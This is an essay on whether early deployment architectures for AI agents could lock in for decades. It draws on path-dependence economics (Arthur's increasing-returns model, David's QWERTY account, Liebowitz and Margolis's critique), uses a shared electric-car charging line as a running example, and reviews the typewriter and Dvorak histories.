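# Could early deployment architectures for AI agents lock in for decades?

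## Three ways to deploy AI agents, and what it means to be locked in

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or writing code. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a train, an agent can buy the ticket. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. An agent's deployment architecture defines who runs it, who holds its memory and access rights, whose instructions prevail, and who can stop it. Agents could be deployed in three ways: people could own them the way they own a laptop, a company could run millions of them as a fleet, or one central system could decide for a whole group of people at once.

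Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether early choices like these can persist for decades after the reasons for them are gone. Their standard examples are the typewriter keyboard and the width of railway track. Whether the same could happen with AI agents is an open question, because agents for the general public are very new and no study has compared the three arrangements over time. Any answer is therefore an inference from theory, older technologies, and what companies and users are doing now.

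### The agents people use now

Agents that write code make up one large group. OpenAI released Codex, its coding and work agent, in April 2025. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than one user in ten ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. (The authors work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors, though nobody else has the usage data.)

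Personal assistants are the newer group. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. It joined a growing number of companies with such products, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that by 2 December the company had extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers.

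OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but only paid plans include dots. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, puts paying users at just over 100 million, so the number of possible dot owners is much closer to 100 million than to 1.2 billion.

Developers have moved faster than the general public. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models from many makers, measures traffic in tokens, which are fragments of text. Agents sent 79% of the tokens on its platform in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). That is a large change for eleven months, although the figure exaggerates how much of the work agents do, because they reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times per task.

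A product can attract many users at launch without locking them in. A person with knowledge of the effort told The Information that OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, reached about four million weekly paying users around its 2025 launch and dropped below one million a few months later.

### Four questions, three arrangements

A personally owned agent is one that the person it serves controls, including how it runs, its memory and its access rights, and that person can replace any part of it. Access rights are the passwords, payment permissions and app connections that let an agent do things. Fleet-operated agents are many agents that one company runs under its own rules, each serving a different customer or task. With centrally coordinated agents, one system decides for a whole group of users or agents and settles the conflicts between them.

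| | Personally owned | Fleet-operated | Centrally coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | The person it serves, at home or on rented private computing | One company | Whoever runs the central system: a company, a public body, a cooperative |
| Who holds memory and access rights? | That person | The company | The central operator, for the whole group |
| Whose instructions prevail when users conflict? | Nobody's, until the owners or their agents strike a deal | The company's rules decide | The central system's decision binds everyone |
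| Who can stop it? | The owner, for that one agent | The company, for all of them; each customer, for one | The central operator, for the whole group at once |

Suppose ten neighbours charge their electric cars from one shared line. The line can charge six cars at once, and a seventh trips the breaker. Each car needs four hours, and all ten are parked at home from ten at night until six in the morning. So the line can deliver 48 car-hours of charging, and the neighbours need 40. Every car can be charged by morning if six charge before two o'clock and the other four afterwards. But if eight households want to be finished by two o'clock, two of them will have to wait.

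If every household owns its agent, the eight agents have to agree among themselves on who charges when. They might take turns, or one household might pay another to wait. Each agent answers to its own household, which keeps its own driving records and can switch off only its own agent. If one neighbour's agent ignores the deal and starts charging anyway, the others have no remedy inside the system, and the breaker trips and cuts off everyone's power.

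In a fleet, a charging company runs ten agents, one per household. Each agent takes instructions from its household, but when eight want the early slot, the company decides by its own rules, which might aim for fairness or might put premium subscribers first. The company holds the driving records and the permissions to control the cars. Any household can cancel, and the company can stop all ten agents in an afternoon. If three households sign up with a rival company, two fleets share one line and neither company has the authority to settle a conflict between them.

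Under central coordination, a single scheduler manages charging for the street. Households send it their charging needs and departure times, and it sends everyone a single timetable. It weighs each household's wishes against those of the nine others, and a household can opt out on its own only by unplugging its car. Anyone who wants to check how the street's charging works needs to inspect only the scheduler, but a fault in it affects all ten cars on the same night.

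All three arrangements could produce the same timetable on a normal evening, but they differ when someone disagrees with a decision or wants to leave, or when something breaks.

Real products mix the three types. OpenAI's dots, for example, are fleet-operated because OpenAI runs the cloud computer. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* that they also draw on the user's past conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, so the company also holds much of the memory. But the user gives the instructions and approves the sensitive steps, and OpenAI is adding a view where users can watch running tasks and stop any of them. According to *Introducing dots*, OpenAI also offers specialist dots to organisations, which adds an employer with views about whose instructions count. On the street, likewise, ten personally owned agents could agree to obey a scheduler that the neighbours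 own together, which would combine personal ownership in the first two rows of the table with central coordination in the third.

### Loyalty and openness

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) instead classify agents by whose interests they serve. A platform agent belongs to a platform company, a business that stands between users and the products, services or posts they want, and serves that company's interests. An agent advocate acts only for its user, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They see these as the ends of a continuum and expect the market to drift toward platform agents by default, because the big platforms already have the users and the data, and have billions of dollars of AI investment to recoup.

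An agent advocate would often be a personally owned agent. But Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents, and they look to small companies to supply advocates. Such a company would probably run a fleet. Its agents might be perfectly loyal when a customer signs up, but the company could change direction later. Kapoor and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is part of why they want capable models that anybody can download and run. Over decades, who controls the agent matters more than how loyally it behaves this year, because whoever controls it will decide how it behaves later.

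Their continuum also has no obvious place for the street's scheduler. Ten loyal advocates would still have to share one line. Kapoor and colleagues concede that advocates don't solve collective action problems on their own, and they propose shared infrastructure to support them: credentials that identify each agent, common communication protocols, and clearinghouses, which would add a little central coordination by securing transactions and monitoring for fraud and collusion.

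Another common division in writing on the economics of agents is based on whom an agent may deal with. On a closed platform, the provider lets its agents deal only with businesses inside its own marketplace, much as an app store works today. The provider can screen out fraudsters, compensate users for an agent's mistakes, and charge for entry. On an open web of agents, any agent can find and deal with any other, as browsers and websites do, but people have to agree on standards and work out how strangers' agents can trust one another. The two differ in interoperability, the ability of agents and services from different makers to work together. In Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, who leads a project to keep agents open, guesses that nine paths out of ten lead to agents under corporate control. This is a campaigner's estimate, and nobody has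 measured the odds.

Raskar conflates openness with ownership, which is a separate matter. A few companies run most of the world's mailboxes, yet a user of any mailbox can email any other. Fleet-operated agents could be just as open. An agent on somebody's own machine would be closed in practice if the only shops and chargers that respond to it belong to one company.

### Path dependence and lock-in

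An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of George Stephenson, who built early railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle were that width. More than half of the world's railway routes still use that spacing.

*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) gives a stricter definition, in which a process is path-dependent if it is not ergodic, meaning that its long-run odds depend on its own history. A random process is ergodic if its past eventually stops mattering, as the starting order of a pack of cards does after enough shuffling. The simplest path-dependent process has two or more end states that are impossible to leave, and chance events along the way determine which one it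 reaches.

Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it requires a greater sacrifice than those who could leave are able or willing to make. David describes it as the region around a stable outcome, which a system leaves only when an outside force or shock changes the conditions. His example is American telephone regulation, which looked settled until microwave transmission arrived in the 1950s and undermined it, eventually leading to the break-up of AT&T. So lock-in need not be permanent. It need not be bad either, since people can be locked in to the best option available.

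Economists disagree about whether lock-in is a problem. Suppose the ten neighbours all use one company's charging system, and a better one would be worth £1,000 to them in total. If replacing the equipment and getting everyone to agree would cost £1,500, they will sensibly stay with the system they have. If it would cost £600, they have what economists call a remediable inefficiency, an inferior outcome that they could replace for less than the gain. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the main critics of the idea of path dependence, argue that only the £600 case is a market failure. They think such cases rarely last, because somebody can make money by fixing them.

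David replies that part of the £1,500 cost may exist only because of the earlier choice. If a different charger would have cost the neighbours an extra £50 at the outset, the earlier choice has left them worse off, even though switching now would be a mistake. This seems right, and it is why early decisions about agents can matter even if nobody could later show that reversing them was worth the money.

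One source of such costs is the network effect, an increase in a product's value to each user as others use it. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) separates direct effects, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one, from indirect effects, as when more owners of a computer attract more software for it. Agents could show both. A direct effect would arise if agents from the same maker dealt with one another more smoothly than with outsiders. An indirect effect would arise if more users attracted more plugins. Keverenge counted more than 4,000 apps within a dot's reach in September 2026, and Сизов counted over 10,000 plugins in December. The increase would fit an indirect effect, but the two counts may not measure quite the same thing, and neither shows that new users attracted the new plugins.

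A switching cost is what a user loses or pays in moving from one product to another. In Klemperer's account it appears whenever customers have made an investment specific to one seller that they would have to repeat with the next: closing a bank account and opening another, say, or learning a new piece of software. With agents the obvious candidate is memory. Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent that has learned about its user over years to give far better service than a newcomer could. (Companies can add to the cost by tying an agent to their other products.)

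A household with a high switching cost can still leave alone if it cares enough to bear it. A household inside a network effect loses something by leaving alone that it would keep if all ten left together, which is hard to arrange. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that switching costs and network effects both depend on incompatibility. Portability, the ability to take memory, instructions and settings from one agent to another, lowers the switching cost. A gateway, a converter that lets two incompatible systems work together without replacing either, weakens the network effect.

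### David's three conditions

The best-known account of how lock-in arises, and one of the earliest, is *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). It argues that three features of the typewriter business in the 1880s and 1890s fixed the QWERTY layout in place. Other economists dispute this history, but the three features can still be used to test any particular decision for lock-in.

**Technical interrelatedness** means that the parts of a system must fit each other. An office's typewriter and its typist's skill were each worth little unless the typist knew that machine's layout. Puffert adds that railways almost never replace all their track and trains at the same time, so each new part has to fit the old ones, and the gauge stays in use longer than any of the equipment built for it. An agent and the devices or services it controls can depend on each other in the same way. If the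 street's chargers accept commands in only one company's format, a household replacing a broken charger or an agent it is tired of will choose one that works with the part it is keeping.

**Increasing returns to adoption** means that the more an option has been adopted, the more the next adopter gains by choosing it. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY, which gave the next office a reason to buy one. (David drew on a formal model of these loops by the economist W. Brian Arthur.) OpenAI's *the work now within reach* describes a loop for agents in which revenue from growing adoption pays for research and computing, and each advance in research improves all of the company's products at once. OpenAI has a strong incentive to promote this advantage. The advantage would also fade if a rival could raise the same money from investors without having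 the users.

**Quasi-irreversibility of investment** means that people have invested money or effort in ways that are hard to reverse. David noticed that by the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so the makers of rival machines adapted to the typists. Something similar could happen in an office full of agents, where swapping one AI model for another is fairly easy but changing the staff's habits is hard. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. Skills take effort to write and test, but they are text, and if another company's agent can follow the same text, users keep most of the benefit of that effort when they switch. So skills meet this condition only to the extent that they are hard to transfer between agents.

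The conditions matter most in combination. Investment that is costly to undo creates switching costs, as Puffert explains, while the other two conditions make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, because so many people would have to switch together. Durable equipment alone creates lock-in only until it wears out. Even with all three conditions, the outcome isn't certain. David wrote that each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely without guaranteeing it, and that one story could not show how much of the world works this way.

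The street's rule about who charges first meets none of the conditions, and the neighbours could change it over a weekend. A command format meets all three if it is built into ten chargers, only one company's agents can use it, and each new household on the line has to match it. The driving records fall in between, because copying them takes a few minutes if the company that holds them allows it, but rebuilding them from nothing takes years.

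## How increasing returns produce lock-in: the formal models

David's account of QWERTY drew on W. Brian Arthur's mathematical model of self-reinforcing choice. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers have no initial preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more of them use it. Eventually everyone drives on the same side, and which side may depend on a minor early event, such as a dog running into the road.

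Economists were slow to accept this kind of reasoning. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur wrote the paper, it went through six years and 14 rewrites before a journal published it in 1989. Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that Arthur's paper has since been cited more than 13,000 times.

### Arthur's model, step by step

Suppose the households of a town choose between two incompatible charging agents, A and B. Each household chooses when its old equipment breaks down. It can't wait, and it keeps its choice for good. Half of the households naturally prefer A (Arthur labels them R) and half naturally prefer B (he labels them S). Each agent also becomes more valuable as more households use it, perhaps because its maker learns from experience. Puffert gives the standard numbers:

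| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R household | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier user of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier user of B |
| S household | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier user of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier user of B |

If the first household is an R, it takes A, because it gets 10 from A and only 8 from B. If the next one is an S, it takes B. Households keep choosing the agent they naturally prefer as long as neither agent is far ahead, because a natural preference worth 2 outweighs a few extra users worth 0.1 each.

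Only the order of arrival is random. Arthur imagines an observer who knows every payoff but doesn't know when anyone's equipment will fail. To this observer, each arrival is equally likely to be R or S, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random.

The lead stops moving randomly when one agent gets far enough ahead to win over the other agent's natural supporters. An S household gives up a preference worth 2 once A's lead is worth more than 2. Each adoption in that lead is worth 0.1, so the household is indifferent at a lead of exactly 20. If households settle ties by their natural preference, the decisive lead is 21, which matches the barrier in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. From then on both types choose A, and each choice adds to A's lead. Mathematicians call this threshold an absorbing barrier because a random walk can reach it but can't leave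 it.

A fair random walk that starts midway between two barriers reaches one of them after an average number of steps equal to the square of its starting distance from either. This market therefore settles after an average of 21² = 441 adoptions, but the number varies widely. Half of such markets would settle within about 335 adoptions, while roughly one in thirteen would still be unsettled after 1,000.

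A and B start with even chances, but if A gets ten households ahead by chance, its probability of eventually taking the whole market rises to 74%. The strength of preferences also affects the odds. If R households preferred A by 4 instead of 2, they would keep choosing A until B led by 41 households, and A would win about two times in three.

### The four properties

Arthur derives four properties of a market with increasing returns.

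Arthur calls a path efficient if, at every stage, the options people chose yield at least as much as those they passed over. Under increasing returns, people can each choose sensibly and still end up on an inefficient path.

The market becomes inflexible. In a flexible market, a small change in payoffs can always affect how many people later choose each option. When A first reaches its decisive lead of 21, a subsidy of 0.2 to each buyer of B would be enough to keep the S households choosing B. After another hundred households have chosen A, the subsidy would have to be more than 10.

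An observer can be sure that one agent will take the market and can work out the odds, but cannot predict which agent it will be, even with complete knowledge of the payoffs.

The process is also non-ergodic, in the sense David later used to define path dependence. If the same households arrived in a different order, the town could end up with the other agent.

None of this holds when returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power, where each new dam has to use a worse site than the last. Then the leading option becomes less attractive as it grows, the barriers push the random walk back toward the middle, and the market ends up evenly split. Lock-in also requires increasing returns to continue for long enough. If each agent stopped improving after its first 15 users, popularity could add at most 1.5, which is less than the natural preference of 2, so both agents would survive. Arthur makes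 the general point that competing technologies can share a market when the gains from experience run out. For AI agents, nobody has established how many users a company needs before another million teach it almost nothing.

Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the market towards it at the outset, because this inflexibility means a modest push works only while the market is still open. David would instead have governments slow the market's commitment until people know more about the options. Both want governments to act early, but David's approach requires much less confidence about which option is best.

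### What interoperability would change

In the basic model, a household gains nothing when a neighbour picks the rival agent, but with interoperability it would. For example, if a shop opened its booking system to agents from every maker to please users of B, users of A would benefit too.

Let θ (theta) be the share of the usual benefit that a household gets from each user of the rival agent, from 0 for no interoperability to 1 for complete interoperability. An R household's payoff from A becomes 10 + 0.1 × (users of A + θ × users of B), and the other payoffs change in the same way. Because each agent's users now also add to the value of its rival, a lead of one household is worth only 0.1 × (1 − θ). The lead at which households that prefer the trailing agent become indifferent rises from 20 to 2 / (0.1 × (1 − θ)).

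Arthur notes that barriers still appear when the payoff from one technology depends on the users of the other, but he doesn't work out this case. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured θ for AI agents.

| θ | Decisive lead | Average adoptions until lock-in | Chance of lock-in within 1,000 adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 441 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 1,681 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 81 | 6,561 | 2% |
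| 1 | none | never | 0% |

Sharing half of the benefit between competing products makes lock-in take nearly four times as long on average. In theory, partial interoperability only delays lock-in, but real markets have a limited number of buyers and products don't last forever. If lock-in would take longer than the product lasts, it never happens.

A single θ is a simplification, because some benefits cross over more easily than others. A shop's booking system can serve everyone's agents, but what a company learns by watching its own agents fail will probably stay inside the company, even with a common protocol.

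### How the worse option can win

In the example so far, neither agent is better for everyone. Arthur has a second example in which one of them is better in the long run and loses anyway. All the households are now alike, and B starts badly but improves three times as fast:

| Earlier users of the same agent | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
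| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first household can have 10 from A or 4 from B, so it takes A. That makes A slightly better for the second household, while B is still worth 4, so the second household and all later ones choose A too. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, the first 100 households get 1,495 in total, compared with 1,885 if all of them had chosen B. But choosing B would have required the earliest households to accept less, 4 instead of 10 for the first, for the benefit of those who came later.

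The households are identical and A wins whatever order they arrive in, so the example shows lock-in to a worse option without path dependence. David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

### The objection from foresight and ownership

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis challenge the second example by asking what the households know. If everyone knows the payoffs, and existing users also benefit as others join, a household that expects more than thirty eventual users will choose B immediately, because it expects everyone else to do the same.

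Arthur told them that he meant something else: each household's payoff depends only on how many adopted before it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that in that case nobody who knew the payoffs would want to go first, with A or with B. Somebody has to pay the pioneers, and whoever owns an option has a reason to do it. They compare the two options to two towns competing for firms, where a landowner can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money from higher rents once the town is thriving. With 100 firms on the way, they calculate, a landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements and a landowner in town B up to 2,090. (They seem to have counted one step too many for B. The corrected figure is 1,750, and B still wins.)

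The same idea works for the charging agents. To make up the difference from A, the owner of B would have to pay the first household 6, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, for a total of 63. The next household would find B as good as A without any payment, and every household after that would prefer B. If the owner then charged each newcomer almost all of B's advantage over A, it would recover the 63 by the 41st household. That investment is small compared with the gain of 390 for the first hundred households.

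This is a strong objection to the second example. It is weaker against the first, in which owners might compete for the market but neither A nor B is better for the town as a whole.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis go on to sort path dependence into three degrees, according to how much harm it does.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and does no harm. The ten neighbours on the shared charging line might pick one of two equally good command formats and keep it for years. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. Perhaps the format can't handle cars that feed power back into the grid, and nobody expected such cars. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is inefficient and could be fixed now, or could have been avoided when people made the choice. The neighbours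 who could gain £1,000 by spending £600 would be in this position if they didn't switch.

In their view, only the third degree conflicts with standard economics, and they wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a case of it in a market.

David finds the third degree close to incoherent. If everyone knows that a switch would leave a surplus after all the costs of negotiating and carrying it out, it is hard to see what keeps them from switching. Such situations will be rare, and he complains that defining the serious form of path dependence this way settles the argument in advance. He also thinks Liebowitz and Margolis dropped an important distinction when they borrowed the idea of remediability from the economist Oliver Williamson. Williamson separated remedies that people can arrange privately from those that need public authority, and a regulator might be able to fix a bad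 outcome that no entrepreneur can.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a different reply in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers. As Puffert recounts, Arrow wrote that the model applies where "expectations are based on limited information". The owner of B will spend 63 on early users only if they believe that B will overtake A. Puffert adds that A can become locked in because both suppliers and adopters mistakenly expect it to stay ahead. Limited information seems normal with a new technology. Companies selling AI agents in 2026 don't know how much each architecture will be worth once it has many millions of users.

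Liebowitz and Margolis could accept all this and call it second-degree path dependence, which they think involves regret but no real inefficiency. So part of the dispute is about words. The choice of label matters a great deal for deciding whether markets have failed, but much less for whether an early arrangement could last for decades. Path dependence of any degree can last that long, and people might now make the second-degree kind of mistake with agents, one that nobody could foresee.

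The three degrees also ignore who gains. In Arthur's first example, the total payoff is much the same whichever agent wins, so the outcome counts as harmless. But half of the town gets the agent it prefers, the other half eventually has to settle for one it likes less, and one company gets all the customers. Puffert and David both argue that who gains matters in its own right. This is surely true of deployment architectures, because a measure of total payoff leaves out who has control.

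### Expectations

Arthur's households consider only past adoption. Farrell and Klemperer point out that this amounts to assuming that they are infinitely impatient and care about how many users an agent has today but not how many it will have next year. More patient households would be more willing to try something new, because they would lose the benefits of the larger network only until others joined them.

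But patience can also make lock-in worse. If people expect others to choose the more popular option, a patient household will compare A with everybody on it to B with almost nobody on it, so an early lead will count for even more than in the basic model. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also found that rational expectations about later choices can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

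Because expectations can fulfil themselves, companies have reason to shape them. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, study competition between firms whose products have network effects. As Klemperer summarises their work, large firms and firms that are good at steering expectations may prefer to be incompatible with their rivals, because compatibility would cancel the advantage of having more users. θ was given in the arithmetic above, but in practice companies have a lot of influence over it, and the one that is ahead has the least reason to raise it.

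Klemperer describes another, more troubling result of theirs. If everyone believes that a company could produce the best product whenever it needed to, customers may stay with the company for that reason, and it may never have to produce that product.

### Too much inertia, or too little

Economists call it excess inertia when people stay with an old standard even though switching would be worthwhile, including the costs to those left behind. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, whose models Farrell and Klemperer survey, found that people can also switch when the benefits don't justify those costs.

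Suppose six households on the street already have chargers that use an old command format, and four newcomers choose a format together. A new format is worth £100 more to each newcomer, but being incompatible with the six older households costs each newcomer £60. The newcomers choose the new format and gain £160 between them. If the split also costs each older household £50, the street as a whole is £140 worse off. Farrell and Saloner call this kind of switch excess momentum. In their two-group model, where the later group can coordinate its choice, excess momentum is the only mistake that can happen.

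Excess inertia becomes possible when the newcomers arrive separately. Each may want the new format but not want to be its only user. Farrell and Saloner compare them to penguins at the edge of the ice, who all want fish but worry that the first one in will meet a predator. One large adopter can solve the problem by going first, since others then have a sizeable group to join. An employer choosing agents for 50,000 staff or a city choosing a charging system for every street could do this.

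Even when later adopters behave sensibly, early adopters have too much influence. Farrell and Saloner found that an adopter always does better by moving earlier, because later adopters have to take the earlier choices into account. Farrell and Klemperer call this the New Hampshire Theorem, presumably after the American state that holds its presidential primary first. The early adopters of AI agents are mostly software developers and people on paid plans, whose needs may differ from those of someone who gets a first agent in 2035.

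### Switching costs hold customers, network effects hold markets

Switching costs, by contrast, let a company charge more to customers it already has. Suppose that leaving a charging company would cost a household £80 in lost driving records and wasted time. Once the household has signed up, the company can charge it up to £80 extra without losing it. In the simplest models, rivals compete for new customers by offering £80 off at the start, so the household pays the same in total as it would without switching costs.

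Klemperer thinks things rarely work out so neatly. When printers are cheap and ink is expensive, people buy too many printers and print too little. In most models, switching costs also raise profits overall, because companies concentrate on their existing customers and compete less for each other's.

But switching costs alone don't tend to give one company the whole market. If a company with many captive customers has to charge everyone the same price, it has an incentive to keep that price high, and a newcomer can then undercut it for customers who haven't signed up with anyone. Large market shares therefore tend to shrink and small ones to grow, the opposite of what happens in Arthur's model. This pattern depends on a steady supply of new customers. If the market stops growing, a newcomer has to persuade existing customers to move and must overcome the full switching cost for each of them.

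So an agent that remembers everything about its user could be very hard to leave in a market that still has five healthy competitors.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The technologies in Arthur's model have no owners who can set prices or subsidize early users. Fleet-operated agents do, which makes Liebowitz and Margolis's objection more convincing. If one company's fleet starts slowly but is clearly better in the long run, investors who foresee this can subsidize its first users.

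The same mechanism works against personally owned agents. Whoever pays the first 63 needs to recover the money from later users, which is difficult if those users control their own agents and can replace any part of them. Klemperer, citing Katz and Shapiro, says that competition favours a technology with a single owner over open alternatives that nobody has the same incentive to promote. A hardware maker might subsidise personal agents to sell home computers, or a government might do so to protect privacy, but a fleet operator has a more obvious way to recover the money. A market win for fleets would therefore be weak evidence that they are the better arrangement, though this doesn't show that they are the worse one.

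The households in Arthur's model also choose only once and pick only one option, whereas someone can subscribe to two companies' agents and use one for shopping and the other for email. Farrell and Klemperer list such double use, along with converters and rapid market growth, among the things that make it easier for newcomers to challenge an established network. They also cite Carl Shapiro's warning that exclusive contracts are especially dangerous in such markets because they prevent double use. Double use doesn't work for central coordination, though. The ten neighbours can't let two schedulers issue conflicting timetables for one line, so the whole group has to choose a single scheduler, at least for as long as the timetable lasts.

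Finally, adopters in Arthur's model never switch products or receive updates. But a company can update all its AI agents overnight, and users can leave at the end of the month, as most ChatGPT Agent users apparently did within months of its launch. Rapid change delays lock-in, because today's users are few compared with those still to come. But it also makes the future harder to predict, and Arrow thought Arthur's model applied when foresight was poor.

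Together, the assumptions fit today's agent subscriptions poorly. They fit better where agents work with long-lived equipment and other people's systems. One example is the chargers' command format, where there may be no single owner to subsidise a better format.

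## Disputed histories: keyboards, video recorders, railway gauges and coal wagons

Arthur's model proves that lock-in can happen under certain assumptions. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether it has happened in real markets and how much harm it did. Economists and historians have argued for decades over the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS video recorder, the width of railway track and the small wagons that carried British coal.

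Accounts of these cases often conflate the claim that a standard outlasted the conditions that produced it with the claim that it kept out something better. The evidence for the first claim is mostly good, but the second is much harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a keyboard or a railway that hardly anybody used.

### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the QWERTY layout for a typewriter with letters on the ends of metal bars. The bars hung in a circle and swung up to strike the paper from below, and neighbouring bars tended to jam. Remington, an arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873.

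QWERTY had no large lead at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rivals soon appeared with layouts that he considers more sensible. The home row of the "Ideal" keyboard held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars, which had no need of QWERTY, began to offer it as an option.

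David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Employers had little reason to train typists on a different layout, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. That left the choice to typists, who learned the layout most offices used.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reject the idea that QWERTY won by luck. They challenge a popular story about a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, in which Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who could touch-type on a Remington, beat a man using a rival machine, the Caligraph. They searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests and demonstrations. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their article published in *Reason*, describes one from February 1889 in which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute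 for five minutes on a Caligraph. His companion, George McBride, typed 129 words a minute blindfolded on the same make of machine. McGurrin had won a New York contest the previous August with 95.8 words a minute.

These reports discredit the story that one lucky contest made QWERTY the standard. Puffert replies that David never relied on that story. In David's account, the contest mattered only modestly, by vindicating touch typing, which schools then taught only for QWERTY. But McBride's case weakens that reply too, since he must have learned to touch-type on a different layout.

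### Who taught the typists

If independent schools taught only QWERTY, the maker of a better keyboard had to sell offices a machine that few people could use. QWERTY's head start would have mattered much less if makers trained typists themselves, because they could have supplied typists along with the machines.

Liebowitz and Margolis favour the view that makers could have solved the problem, and they note in Reason that typewriter companies ran placement services for typists as late as 1923. But Puffert points out that they present no evidence of makers offering training in the years when QWERTY became dominant. David showed that third parties taught QWERTY, but neither side has established what share of typists learned from them rather than from makers.

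*On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) describes two early typing teachers. William Wyckoff began teaching a six-finger method to his shorthand pupils in Ithaca, New York, in 1878. In 1882 he and his partners acquired the exclusive right to sell Remington's typewriters. That same year, Elizabeth Longley presented an eight-finger method in Cincinnati and started teaching it at her own school, using lessons she had written for the Remington. Louis Traub, the opponent McGurrin defeated, came from Longley's school, so at least one person there used a rival layout.

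Wyckoff's career suggests that Liebowitz and Margolis were right that one business could both teach typing and sell typewriters, but he sold QWERTY machines, which weakens their argument. Longley, an independent teacher who built her course around the Remington, fits David's account better, though two teachers are too few to show how most typists learned.

Yasuoka and Yasuoka also point out that Remington, Caligraph and three other leading typewriter companies came under a single holding company, the Union Typewriter Company, in March 1893. All five adopted QWERTY, and it was the de facto standard by June 1898. David attributes the outcome to many separate decisions, but the merger raises the possibility that a few executives made an important one together. However, Yasuoka and Yasuoka mention no order to standardise, and a common owner might simply have followed the supply of trained typists.

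### The Dvorak trials

The claim that QWERTY kept out a better keyboard rests mainly on the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy report, and got a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International. They write in Reason that 14 typists retrained on Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, improved by 28% with further training on QWERTY.

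The report measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, in which three typists had initially scored zero, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. The averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests alone removed almost half of the group's measured improvement. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose the typists. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the officer who conducted the experiment.

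Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, and published it in 1956. Ten typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that the Dvorak group was less accurate. Strong advised the government against switching.

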